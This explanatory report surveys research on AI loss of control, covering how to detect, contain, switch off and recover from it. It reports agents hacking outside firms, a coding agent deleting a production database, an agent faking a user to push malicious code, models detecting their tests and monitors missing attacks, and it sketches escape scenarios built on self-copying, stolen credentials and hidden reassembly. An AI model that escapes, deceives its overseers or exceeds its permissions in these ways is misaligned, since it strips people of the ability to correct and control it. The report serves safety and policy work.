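# Whether humanity could regain control after AGI arrives

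## What does it mean to lose control of AI and regain it?

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry in the early days of computing. Most research since then has focused on prevention, by trying to build systems that do what their makers intend. Far less deals with what people could do after losing control, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) dates the most relevant work to the preceding year. Governments have also begun to consider the problem. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, spoke of future AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", according to a House of Lords Library briefing. The British government had already commissioned a study of emergency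 responses from RAND, an American research organisation.

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) vary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines it as AI that matches people at most cognitive work, and takes this to imply a highly autonomous system that could do most economically valuable remote jobs. Superintelligence means AI far beyond human level at any cognitive work. Control might be lost before either exists. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares definitions of loss of control and finds that some researchers tie it to superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

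The systems that matter most today are agents, meaning AI that plans and works through many steps with little or no human supervision. Agents act on their surroundings, for instance by writing files, using websites or handing jobs to other agents. By late 2026 they do a good deal of skilled work alone. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration*, estimated that in October its agents finished 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents had a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that such abilities are getting harder to measure. Agents do not always stay within the limits their operators set. Stanciuc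 (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three other firms. Stanciuc also reported, in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (2026), that Britain's AI Security Institute saw agents from the same two companies take unauthorised actions in its own tests.

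### Extremely costly, or impossible

Discussions often start with the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by 29 national governments. It defines loss of control as a situation in which general-purpose AI is operating outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), instead used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left unclear whether the definition covered cases where recovery was extremely difficult but still possible. The new wording includes those cases.

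That change matters because the two halves of the definition require different work. If recovery is extremely costly, a response plan is worth having because someone could carry it out. If recovery is impossible, Gruetzemacher argues, no response plan helps, so the useful work is to find such scenarios in advance and change the world so that recovery would be costly but possible. Engineers could, for example, build robots that stop working unless human-run infrastructure periodically renews their authorisation. Even if recovery were impossible, people might survive in a marginal role that they could not change.

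Whether humanity can regain control depends on people as much as on machines. Cutting power to a whole country may be physically possible, but a recovery that relies on it is impossible in practice if no government would give the order because it would kill patients on life support and stop food deliveries. A country with food reserves and backup power might be able to act against the same AI. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that leaders are more likely to authorise drastic measures if they expect the harm to be manageable.

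Experts disagree about whether any of this will happen. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control would require AI capable of undermining human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives the system enough access to do harm. Some experts find even human extinction plausible. Others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. In February 2026 the report judged that existing systems were not capable enough, partly because agents failed at longer tasks, and the Singapore Consensus still called current capabilities insufficient in July. OpenAI's figures weaken the point about longer tasks. But the report also based its judgement on the fact that a system would have to combine concealment, long-range planning and resistance to countermeasures over extended periods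 in the real world, and finishing a day's research task is not evidence that it can.

### How bad, and how hard to stop

RAND's definition is broader. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), the study that the British government commissioned, defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. This definition does not depend on how hard it is to recover, so it would arguably cover a failure that could have become a catastrophe but that staff ended within the hour. The breadth helps anyone running an alarm system, because nobody knows in the first hour how hard an incident will be to end. It is less useful for asking whether people could regain control, because it groups easy cases with hopeless ones.

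The *Playbook*, which Stix and colleagues wrote at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grades the cases instead. The team reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions of loss of control. Only 12 had enough detail for an estimate of the economic damage. The team ranked these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). Interrupting the harm means stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall; standing the fallen ones up again is a separate job. Three degrees came out of this:

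- Deviation covers events that do limited harm and are easy to stop. A coding agent deleted a company's production database after users had told it to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator bought an item when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion in damage, an inflation-adjusted threshold that the US government used in 2011 to decide when a cyberattack on data counts as a national-level event.
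- Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually pull the affected systems offline while the AI resists removal.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. The remaining four scenarios belong here, and all of them end in human extinction.

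The team does not count deviations as loss of control, because researchers use the term for something much larger. By this standard, the agent hacks of 2026 are also deviations, unless their damage turns out to exceed the threshold.

The scheme gives officials terms to distinguish a deleted database from the end of the world, but its measurements are weaker. The team could not estimate persistence separately, so it used the same dollar figure for both scales. Every scenario that scores high on one therefore scores high on the other, and the graph has no place for an event that does modest damage each year but cannot be stopped. The team also excluded human disempowerment, one of the main candidates for such an event, as too uncertain to assess.

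Stix and colleagues also argue that society will probably reach what they call a state of vulnerability, in which at least one advanced system has, or could get, enough capability, resources and permissions for a single malfunction to cause a bounded or strict loss of control. The malfunction could be misalignment, where the AI acts on goals that conflict with human intentions, or an ordinary fault. Society can be in this state before anything has gone wrong. The argument is theoretical and the team attaches no probability to it, but it explains why they call for emergency plans even if researchers solve alignment.

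### An adversary, or nobody in particular

Gruetzemacher separates adversarial from accidental loss of control. In an adversarial loss, an AI system works against the people trying to control it. For example, an agent might copy itself to outside servers and, when its developer begins deleting the copies, make new ones under stolen credentials. The loss is still adversarial if the agent is not conscious or malicious, as long as its behaviour serves some goal and changes in response to what the defenders do.

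People can also lose control accidentally, without such an opponent. Suppose thousands of companies run agents that bid for electricity. Each agent does roughly what its owner asked, but their reactions to one another drain the supply before any human operator can step in. The loss can also be slow, as people hand over decisions until they lack the skills or the collective will to take them back, which researchers call gradual disempowerment. The House of Lords Library briefing lists ordinary causes: decisions too fast or opaque for anyone to check, misplaced trust in automated advice, and competitive pressure to automate further than oversight can follow.

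An adversarial AI and a runaway process call for different responses because only the adversary adapts. Against an adversary, authorities would have to escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they had confirmed that the threat was gone. A runaway process stops once something breaks the feedback loop that drives it, so an automatic circuit breaker like those that halt stock trading may be enough, and operators can reset it quickly. If authorities mistook an adversary for a runaway process, a quick reset would restore the system's access. If they made the opposite mistake, a long national shutdown would do needless harm.

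Gruetzemacher also classes slow dependence as accidental, but circuit breakers are poorly suited to it. A breaker trips when a reading jumps past a limit, and reliance that builds up over ten years may never produce such a jump. Tripping the breaker would also cut off services that people by then cannot do without. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this passive loss of control separately from its main discussion, which covers only AI that actively undermines control.

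### From detection to recovery

A response to either kind has five stages, similar to those computer security teams use for break-ins. Response capacity is a society's ability to complete all five in time.

Regaining control starts with detecting its loss, which fails when the warning signs look like normal operation. Somani and colleagues found that much of today's detection depends on tests that developers run on their own models before release, with little outside checking. Some models can now detect when they are being tested. According to the Singapore Consensus, Apollo Research saw so much of this in Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence about the model's alignment. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, may run where no one is monitoring them. A gradual loss of control is even harder to detect because there may be no identifiable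 moment when it happened.

Verification means establishing what is happening, how serious it is and whether an adversary is involved. It can fail if a false alarm shuts down something vital or if people argue for too long. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, which leaves room for such arguments. Some incidents may also move faster than people can make decisions.

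Containment stops the system from acting or spreading by cutting off what it needs to run, mainly computing hardware, networks and power. If the AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices, the prepared measures may come too late to reach it.

A contained system can still come back, so a separate stage, neutralisation, aims to remove the threat so that normal services can safely restart. After an accidental loss of control, this may be as simple as disabling the mechanism the agents used to coordinate. For an adversarial loss, Gruetzemacher imagines a system that has hidden pieces of itself across consumer devices, along with a small program that follows the news and reassembles the system when reports suggest that the authorities are lifting restrictions. The scenario is speculative and assumes a very capable AI, but it shows how a response could appear to succeed and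 then fail once the networks are restored.

Recovery has to repair the damage from both the incident and the response to it. If data centres or networks stay off for days, supply chains may break, and a long blackout threatens lives directly. Recovery fails if essential services do not return in time. Gruetzemacher adds that it also fails if services return but the emergency has left power concentrated in a few hands or closed off choices that people would later want.

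His framework leaves detection and verification aside, and he holds that a response should work even when both are poor. That seems optimistic for any measure that needs a political decision. He himself says that shutting down critical infrastructure would require very high confidence about what is happening, and that this confidence may not come quickly.

### Two expectations

Some people expect any response to come too late or be too weak. Gruetzemacher thinks so little work on the subject exists because many who take the danger seriously, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, assume that a loss of control to a superintelligent system would be unmanageable. A more modest version of the view is that a response could fail even without superintelligence, because institutions without agreed thresholds hesitate, companies have commercial reasons to keep their systems running, and by the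 time the danger is obvious, too much may depend on the AI for anyone to turn it off.

Others, including Gruetzemacher, think a response could still be decisive. AI runs on physical machines that need electricity and connections, and even a superintelligence is bound by some limits, including mathematical ones. On this view, defenders can succeed without outsmarting the system if they leave it only uncertain routes to power, such as persuading people, where it may fail or give itself away. Gruetzemacher grants that his example safeguards need much more technical detail and that it is unclear which organisation could manage the task.

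The two camps often have different moments in mind. A superintelligence that already runs the power grid is much harder to regain control of than an agent that has just escaped and still depends on servers that investigators can find. Gruetzemacher describes a narrow period after an escape in which even a highly capable system has no backup infrastructure yet. An optimist has to believe that people would notice and act within that period, or that they have prepared well enough to survive if they don't.

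## When would a loss of control become permanent?

People can recover from a loss of control only if they still have some way to act against the AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) makes the best-known argument that they might not have one.

### A lead that nobody can challenge

A decisive strategic advantage is a position strong enough to let its holder dominate the world. Bostrom argues that the first superintelligent system might gain one and use it to form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.

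In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom starts with the speed of the takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In past races for strategic technologies, the runner-up usually trailed by a few months to a few years. If the takeoff lasts days, a project that begins it three months early finishes before anyone else has started. If it lasts decades, several projects advance together and none can dominate the others. If it lasts months or years, he thinks either outcome is possible. His argument also requires that the leading system be able to turn its intellectual lead into power over the physical world, despite human resistance, and that its goals lead it to do so. On goals, he relies on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so nobody can assume that a very intelligent system will have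 human scruples.

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to rule the world. Walker, in *Superintelligent takeover*, a magazine article based on Bostrom's chapter, attributes this to human scruples that might not restrain an AI. But it is doubtful that the Americans had a decisive advantage. They had only a few bombs in the first year, and the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of a large part of its territory and army. If the world's only nuclear arsenal was not enough to take over the world, a lead in intelligence might not be enough either.

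The case for a permanent loss of control depends most on a large gap between the leading AI system and everyone else. Without one, governments and companies with comparable AI could push back against the leading system, whatever its goals. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued in *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage* (2019) that a leader could gain a decisive advantage even without a very fast takeoff. If AI packs decades of technical progress into a few years, a one-year lead could matter as much as a lead of decades used to.

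The size of the gap required also depends on the defenders. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. Gruetzemacher therefore hopes that more resilient infrastructure could make such an advantage unattainable. A loss of control could also be permanent without such an advantage. If an AI destroyed itself and civilisation in the same attack, it would not control the world afterwards, but humanity would not recover.

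### What would keep a bad outcome in place

Gaining control of the world does not guarantee keeping it. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorts catastrophes that destroy humanity's long-term potential by the outcome that becomes permanent: a world without humans, a world in which civilisation has collapsed and cannot recover, or a dystopia in which civilisation survives in a terrible form that nobody can escape.

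His premises are that humanity could have a long and valuable future, and that some events would leave no way back to it. The argument depends mainly on the second premise. Extinction plainly fits it, but a collapse or a dystopia fits only if something prevents recovery, and we cannot establish that by definition. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he granted that an inescapable dystopia may sound technologically impossible for now, but said present trends would not have to change much to produce one.

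Researchers call this kind of permanence lock-in. *What is lock-in?* quotes one definition, under which a feature of the world is locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* distinguishes lock-in from persistent path-dependence, in which an early event greatly affects the eventual outcome without determining it. It counts the arrival of AGI as a key moment of lock-in, particularly if people hand over control to AI, willingly or not.

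Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman supplied a mechanism in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). They argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to keep an institution and its goals stable for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They say much less about how likely anyone is to do it. Their argument has three premises:

- Computers can store a detailed description of someone's values indefinitely without losing any of it.
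- An institution that AGI systems run could pursue those values competently and faithfully.
- If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, no outside force would be likely to stop it.

Storage is the easy part, since computers already make perfect copies. The argument depends mostly on the word "faithfully", because somebody must first have solved alignment well enough to build AI that does exactly what its founders wanted. That fits a dictator with obedient machines better than a loss of control, in which the machines do something their makers never chose. The third premise is also demanding, because most of the world's powers would have to agree, or one of them would need something like Bostrom's decisive advantage.

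### Why nothing has lasted so far

The case against permanence rests mostly on history. The Nazis promised a thousand-year Reich but held power for twelve years. The Soviet Union had a single party, a huge secret police and eventually thousands of nuclear weapons, but it broke up after 69 years. Rulers die, and their successors want other things. Khrushchev denounced Stalin within three years of his death, and China began to dismantle Mao's economic system within a few years of Mao's death. Institutions that last tend to change. The Catholic Church is nearly two thousand years old, but in 1965 it endorsed a form of religious liberty that nineteenth-century popes had condemned. Machines also break down, usually much sooner than long-lived institutions do. Anyone who calls an outcome permanent therefore has to explain why it wouldn't end or change in these ways.

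"AGI and Lock-In" examines why institutions usually change and argues that AGI could remove many of those causes. An AI official does not age, and an exact copy can replace one that fails. If later systems begin to interpret the founding values differently, the institution can consult an early copy or restore it. A state with loyal AI staff would not depend on soldiers and clerks who may one day refuse an order. Backups in many places protect against fires, earthquakes and wars, and a world government has no foreign rivals.

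Keeping copies of an AGI works well against death and succession, but drift in values is harder to rule out. People's values seem to be made up of habits and intuitions that new experiences can shift, and the same may be true of AGI. Restoring an early copy undoes the drift, but that copy knows nothing about the world it must now judge. It may make bad decisions unless it learns about that world, and learning may shift its values as well. Identical copies share their weaknesses, so one flaw could make them all fail at once.

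Even small risks add up over very long periods. Suppose an AI regime has a 1 in 10,000 chance of collapsing each year. It would have about a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, but practically no chance of lasting a million. To have even a one-in-three chance of lasting a million years, it would need an annual risk of around one in a million. The claim that an AI regime would last millions of years is therefore much harder to support than the claim that it would last a thousand, which would be effectively permanent for anyone alive today and for their great-grandchildren.

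A larger weakness of the historical argument is that if a regime of AI systems decayed, or one system overthrew another, the successor might also be an AI. When the Soviet Union fell, only other people could take over. Drift and decay are therefore good reasons to doubt that any particular set of values would last forever, but much weaker reasons to expect people to regain control.

The physical breakdown of AI's infrastructure would give people a better chance of regaining control, at least for a while. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with enough mines, factories, chip plants and robots to maintain themselves and multiply without human labour. Until AI reaches that point, it depends on people to keep its power stations running. Those people could refuse, though they might not if the AI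 paid or threatened them. Once AI is self-sufficient, people can no longer count on outlasting it. On this view, a takeover could happen well before it became irreversible.

### Too late before anything has happened

Permanence might also come first. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that the date to watch is the point of no return, when people who want to reduce the danger lose the ability to make much difference. It could come years before any AI holds political power. He gives three ways this could happen:

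- A developer has a superhuman agent safely contained, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers are about to build and release their own, and there is no time to persuade them not to. The conquest may take years, but people can no longer prevent it.
- Weaker AI systems spread through the economy and make so much money that politicians cannot slow development or keep AI out of powerful positions.
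- AI that is good at little except persuasion makes politics so tribal that neither governments nor AI projects will take the danger seriously.

All three assume that only action before some date can prevent the takeover, and that nothing after that date will give people another chance to act. The second assumption is more open to question. It is quite plausible in the first scenario, where the rival systems are nearly ready and time has run out, but weaker in the other two, where the obstacle is political, because a disaster can change politics quickly. In Gardels's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Stuart Russell recalls the head of an AI company who expects governments to step in only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and who regards that as the best case. If that executive is right, economic interests could block action for years and then give way within weeks.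 But the first disaster big enough to change minds might also be too big to recover from.

A single date for the permanent loss of control may be misleading. Kokotajlo allows that people could lose influence over several years, and that this may already have begun. "Gradual Disempowerment" likewise argues that the loss could become irreversible without a sudden seizure of power. People who are losing influence slowly still have some, so it makes sense for them to use it even if their best opportunity has passed.

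Russell describes a different threshold, which he thinks is very hard to see. Society crosses it when the time left before AI escapes control becomes shorter than the time needed to learn how to control it. Gardels reports that most of the people Russell talks to believe this has already happened. Crossing this threshold is not a point of no return in Kokotajlo's sense, because governments could still gain time by slowing AI development, and researchers could find a way to control AI sooner. Kokotajlo has since helped to write a proposal for delaying superintelligence, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which he discussed on a Lawfare podcast. This suggests he does not think it is already too late.

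### Christiano's three-year warning

In November 2026 Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto and warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on human ratings, later led safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he said anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

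Christiano has given several estimates of the risk, which cover different periods and rest on different assumptions. In September, his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) put the overall risk at 4% over one year and 15% over three. In the lectures he said the three-year risk was something like a coin flip if development continued as fast as possible. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from the same month as the lectures, he put the one-year risk nearer to 10% than to 1%, and gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. The coin-flip estimate assumes that governments do not slow development, so it does not contradict the 15%. His one-year estimate seems to have risen since September, although "nearer to 10% than to 1%" is imprecise.

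His reasons concern the next few years in particular:

- AI may soon automate AI research. Better systems would then do more and better research, which would produce still better systems. Within six months of full automation, he thinks, there could be more algorithmic progress than in nearly a decade since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.
- Developers train agents to earn as much reward as they can, which may teach them to seek power and hide what they have done. He pointed to a British government test in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code and created a fake user to help persuade the human maintainer to accept it.
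- Slowing down may not be possible when it matters. Companies cannot protect their models well enough, so a model that one of them held back for safety could leak, or a rival could steal it.
- Companies and governments may not notice in time that things are going wrong. An AI could also confuse the public about who was to blame, as Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reported from the lectures. To someone in the street, an official attempt to shut down AI might look like a government abusing its power.

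When a loss of control would become permanent depends mainly on how quickly research is automated. If that takes ten years, the other problems remain, but people have more time to work on them. Christiano calls the evidence for a self-reinforcing loop very uncertain and thinks full automation could take from several months to several years. OpenAI's figures for October fit either end of that range, since its agents still failed at many research tasks but were improving quickly.

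Christiano's numbers are a judgement about timing, and he says they don't come from a model. They carry some weight because of who he is. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. Even so, Fortune (2023) quoted him as putting the chance of an AI takeover that killed most people at 10 to 20%, with no deadline. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds his account remarkably close to what Christiano might have said in 2016, except for the timing.

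Christiano told Patel that companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets. Otherwise China might steal a superintelligence while it was still improving, and the companies could not then slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. The theft would be a point of no return for them, even if nothing visible had happened yet.

### What it is worth to keep a way back

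Nobody can say with confidence where these thresholds lie. Economists have a standard argument that such uncertainty favours caution when a step is irreversible. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set it out in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using choices such as whether to log a redwood forest. A society that leaves the trees standing can still cut them down in ten years, but it cannot undo the logging. If people expect to learn more about what the forest is worth, leaving it alone has an extra benefit, usually called option value. This holds even for a decision-maker who cares only about the average result.

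Suppose a government could hand its power grid to an AI system now or wait one period. The system brings a benefit of 20 in the first period. In the second, it has an 80% chance of proving sound and bringing 100, and a 20% chance of proving flawed and doing 300 of damage. By waiting, the government gives up the first 20 but finds out whether the system is sound.

| Choice | If sound (80%) | If flawed (20%) | Average result |
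|---|---|---|---|
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deploy now, with no way back | 120 | −280 | 40 |
| Wait, then deploy only if sound | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Deploy now, with a free way back | 120 | 20 | 100 |

Waiting is worth twice as much as deploying now, because it avoids the damage and delays deployment only briefly. A government that compared only "now" with "never" would miss this option and deploy, since 40 is better than 0. If the odds were the same but the government could withdraw the system without losing anything, it should deploy at once.

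Waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime. If the flaw would show up only in use, the government would still have to deploy in the second period without knowing whether the system was flawed. That would yield an average of 20, so it would do better to start now. A small, reversible trial might be better than either. Another country might also release the same system during the wait and expose everyone to the same second-period gamble. If the chance of that is above two in three, waiting loses its advantage in this example. Delay can also do permanent harm, for instance to patients who die before AI finds a cure.

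The "extremely costly" recovery in the definition of loss of control falls between free recovery and no recovery. If withdrawing a flawed system means a loss of 50, the government in the example should still deploy now, because deploying averages 90 and waiting averages 80. If the loss is 200, deploying now averages 60 and the government should wait. The two choices break even at a loss of 100, five times the benefit that the government gives up by waiting.

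## Can a dangerous AI system be switched off?

A law can empower a minister to order a shutdown, but the order works only if someone can find the machines running the system and stop them. Whether they can do this depends on where the system runs, who controls the machines and what else runs on them.

### What makes a system hard to unplug

Officials at the British Foreign Office once asked Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, whether people could just unplug AI if it got too dangerous. In his written answer, *Can’t we just unplug it?*, Sourbut spends little time on why an AI might resist. (A system with a task to finish will often do better at it if nobody turns it off halfway.) He looks at the mechanics instead, and lists six properties that make anything hard to unplug, from wildfires to large banks:

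- Rapidity: the system gains power faster than people can react. A pandemic is slow next to an explosion, but it can still outrun a government.
- Imperceptibility: people fail to notice how powerful the system has become, or they notice and don't see the danger, as with officers who plan a coup while everyone trusts them.
- Robustness: the system has no single part whose failure would stop it. Software engineers build services this way on purpose, and even plan for somebody literally cutting the power to some of their machines.
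- Dependence: removing the system would damage other things people value, and whoever stands to lose has a reason to oppose the removal.
- Defence: the system can hit back, or threaten to, with weapons, hacking, propaganda or legal protection.
- Expansionism: the system grows or copies itself. Exponential growth is easy to miss at first and then very fast, and new copies can replace any that people destroy. Firefighters sometimes have to wait until a wildfire runs out of fuel.

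Robustness alone does not seem enough to make a system very hard to unplug, although Sourbut thinks that enough of any one property can do so. A video-streaming service may run on thousands of servers across several continents, but its owner can still shut it down quickly because it has administrator access to all of them. Redundancy protects a service against accidents and outsiders, but it prevents a deliberate shutdown only when nobody controls all the parts. This is true of the internet and would be true of an AI with copies on other people's machines.

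Companies have their own reasons to build robust products that customers depend on. Sourbut expected the more hostile properties, such as defence and expansion, to appear mostly after AI systems understand their own situation. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had at least reached machines nobody meant them to use.

### Where the switches are

Different people own the different things an AI system needs. Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, call whoever has technical control at a given level its "intervention owner". This may not be the company that developed the AI. Every level also has narrow and broad forms of intervention, and the broad ones do more collateral damage. Roughly, the options look like this:

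| Level | Who controls it | Narrow action | Broad action | What else the broad action stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | The developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model | Block one account | Withdraw the model | Every product built on the model |
| Credentials | The business running the agent, and the services it logs in to | End one session | Revoke all the business's agent accounts | The business's other automated work |
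| Network | Internet providers and companies' own network staff | Block one address | Disconnect many networks | Payments, calls and other ordinary traffic |
| Chips | The data centre's operator, or a licensing body if the chips need a licence | Disconnect one chip | Stop a whole class of chips | Other customers' computing |
| Data centre | The operator and its electricity supplier | Shut down one cluster | Cut power to the site | Every service hosted there |

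Withdrawing access is quick, but it works only on copies that the developer or its partners host. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials (passwords and digital keys) that the agent needs to get into other systems. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, the company says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That can be true only of credentials the operator knows about. If an agent has stolen a password, someone else has to revoke it, and they may not yet know it was stolen.

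All of these switches depend on a person or a program noticing that something is wrong. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set up an AI monitor that reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to danger. Staff must pause the activity unless they determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. Anthropic's published results are less reassuring. In tests reported with its Claude Opus 4.6 model, it ran 40 simulated attacks past its monitor ten times each. The monitor caught 8 of the attacks every time, 12 only some of the time, and 20 never.

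An operator can disconnect a chip only if someone knows where it is. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security circuits through each chip, each of which would let the chip's essential logic run only if that circuit had recently received authorisation. To renew its authorisation, a circuit would generate a one-time number and send it, probably through the chip's owner, to an authoriser, who would approve it with a secret key. The chip would stop working if approvals stopped, so nobody would have to send an "off" signal to a shielded machine in an unknown place, which no one can do reliably.

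The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a similar operating licence in 2024. It said countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate to ensure that all the chips carried the mechanism. Licensing also does not control unlicensed chips already in use, and it makes the authoriser's key extremely valuable, because anyone who stole it might keep a rogue system running. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also suggests limiting the connections between chips in data centres and deciding beforehand which AI abilities, such as autonomous replication, should trigger a halt.

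Someone still has to choose among these switches during the incident. Ji and colleagues propose that officials ask where the incident is coming from, what the least disruptive way to stop it is, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, it may take only minutes to answer these questions and have the developer block the account. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, officials may not even know where the incident is coming from, and they may need several broad measures at once from companies that have never worked together.

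### How much to shut down

Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures by how much infrastructure they disrupt. He starts from five things an advanced AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production and electricity.

Class 0 measures are local. They may isolate a system or, at most, disrupt a single data centre, and a developer can often carry them out alone. Class 1 measures restrict critical infrastructure, for example by shutting down cloud regions, cutting networks or recalling robots. In Class 2, authorities shut off power and production on a large scale. Gruetzemacher expects this would harm billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water, so he reserves it for cases where humanity is about to lose control of its future.

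The step from Class 0 to Class 1 would probably be abrupt. Gruetzemacher thinks an incident too big for one data centre would usually involve many copies or many agents, so authorities are unlikely to need to close only two or three. A government that had practised only on small incidents would then have to go straight to regional or national measures.

Each class includes escalating steps for use against an adversary and circuit breakers for runaway processes. Gruetzemacher borrows the escalation ladder from nuclear strategy. Officials would start with targeted isolation, then move to network disruption and finally infrastructure shutdown, with more senior approval at each step. He models the breakers on systems such as power grids, which disconnect automatically when their frequency goes wrong, and nuclear reactors, which shut down when a safety reading passes its limit. A breaker should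 also fail safe, so that tampering with it disconnects the system.

Automatic breakers are poorly suited to Class 2 because one false alarm could black out a country. Gruetzemacher reluctantly makes an exception for incidents that have already damaged people's ability to respond. A breaker with an extreme threshold might then be the only response that still works, but anyone who wanted to cause a blackout could target it.

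He suggests that a class of measures becomes justified once an incident has done about as much damage as the measures would do. This rule counts only the damage already done. Suppose a network shutdown would cost $100 billion, and an incident has cost $1 billion so far and doubles every day. Officials following the rule would wait almost a week, while the incident did another $99 billion of damage, and then order the same shutdown. An AI that was preparing to do harm but had not yet done any would not trigger the rule. The damage still to come is a better guide, but officials would have to estimate it while knowing very little about the system.

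How hard an AI is to switch off also depends separately on how capable it is and how deeply it has embedded itself. A swarm of weak agents on cloud servers and household devices could be harder to remove than a very capable system that has only just escaped, because closing data centres would leave many of the copies running. Class 1 works only if the AI depends on infrastructure that authorities can reach.

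Whatever the class, authorities have to neutralise the AI before they lift the containment. If they only disconnect a region's data centres for a week, the AI's files will still be on the disks, and the software flaws it used and the passwords it stole will still be there. Restoring power and connections would then recreate the conditions under which it escaped. Gruetzemacher describes this as resetting the clock, but a second escape could be worse than the first because the AI may have learned from its failure.

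After an accident, operators could restart their machines in a restricted "safe mode" and check them before returning to normal. Against an adversary, the surest method is to replace the network and computing equipment, or never to reconnect it. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage was already close to existential. Each day spent neutralising the threat adds to the harm from the shutdown, so operators would come under pressure to reconnect before they were confident it was safe.

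### Three last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, asked what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had already spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. He assumed that the AI might survive without human maintenance. He examined three measures with global reach and found serious problems with each.

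The most violent option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, created by detonating a nuclear warhead in space, which can damage electronics on the ground. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, which could destroy small components attached to it. But a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth of its strength, and the materials and design of large data centres may also offer good protection. Long power lines are much more exposed, so the attack could wreck the electricity grid but leave many of the AI's servers intact, though without mains power.

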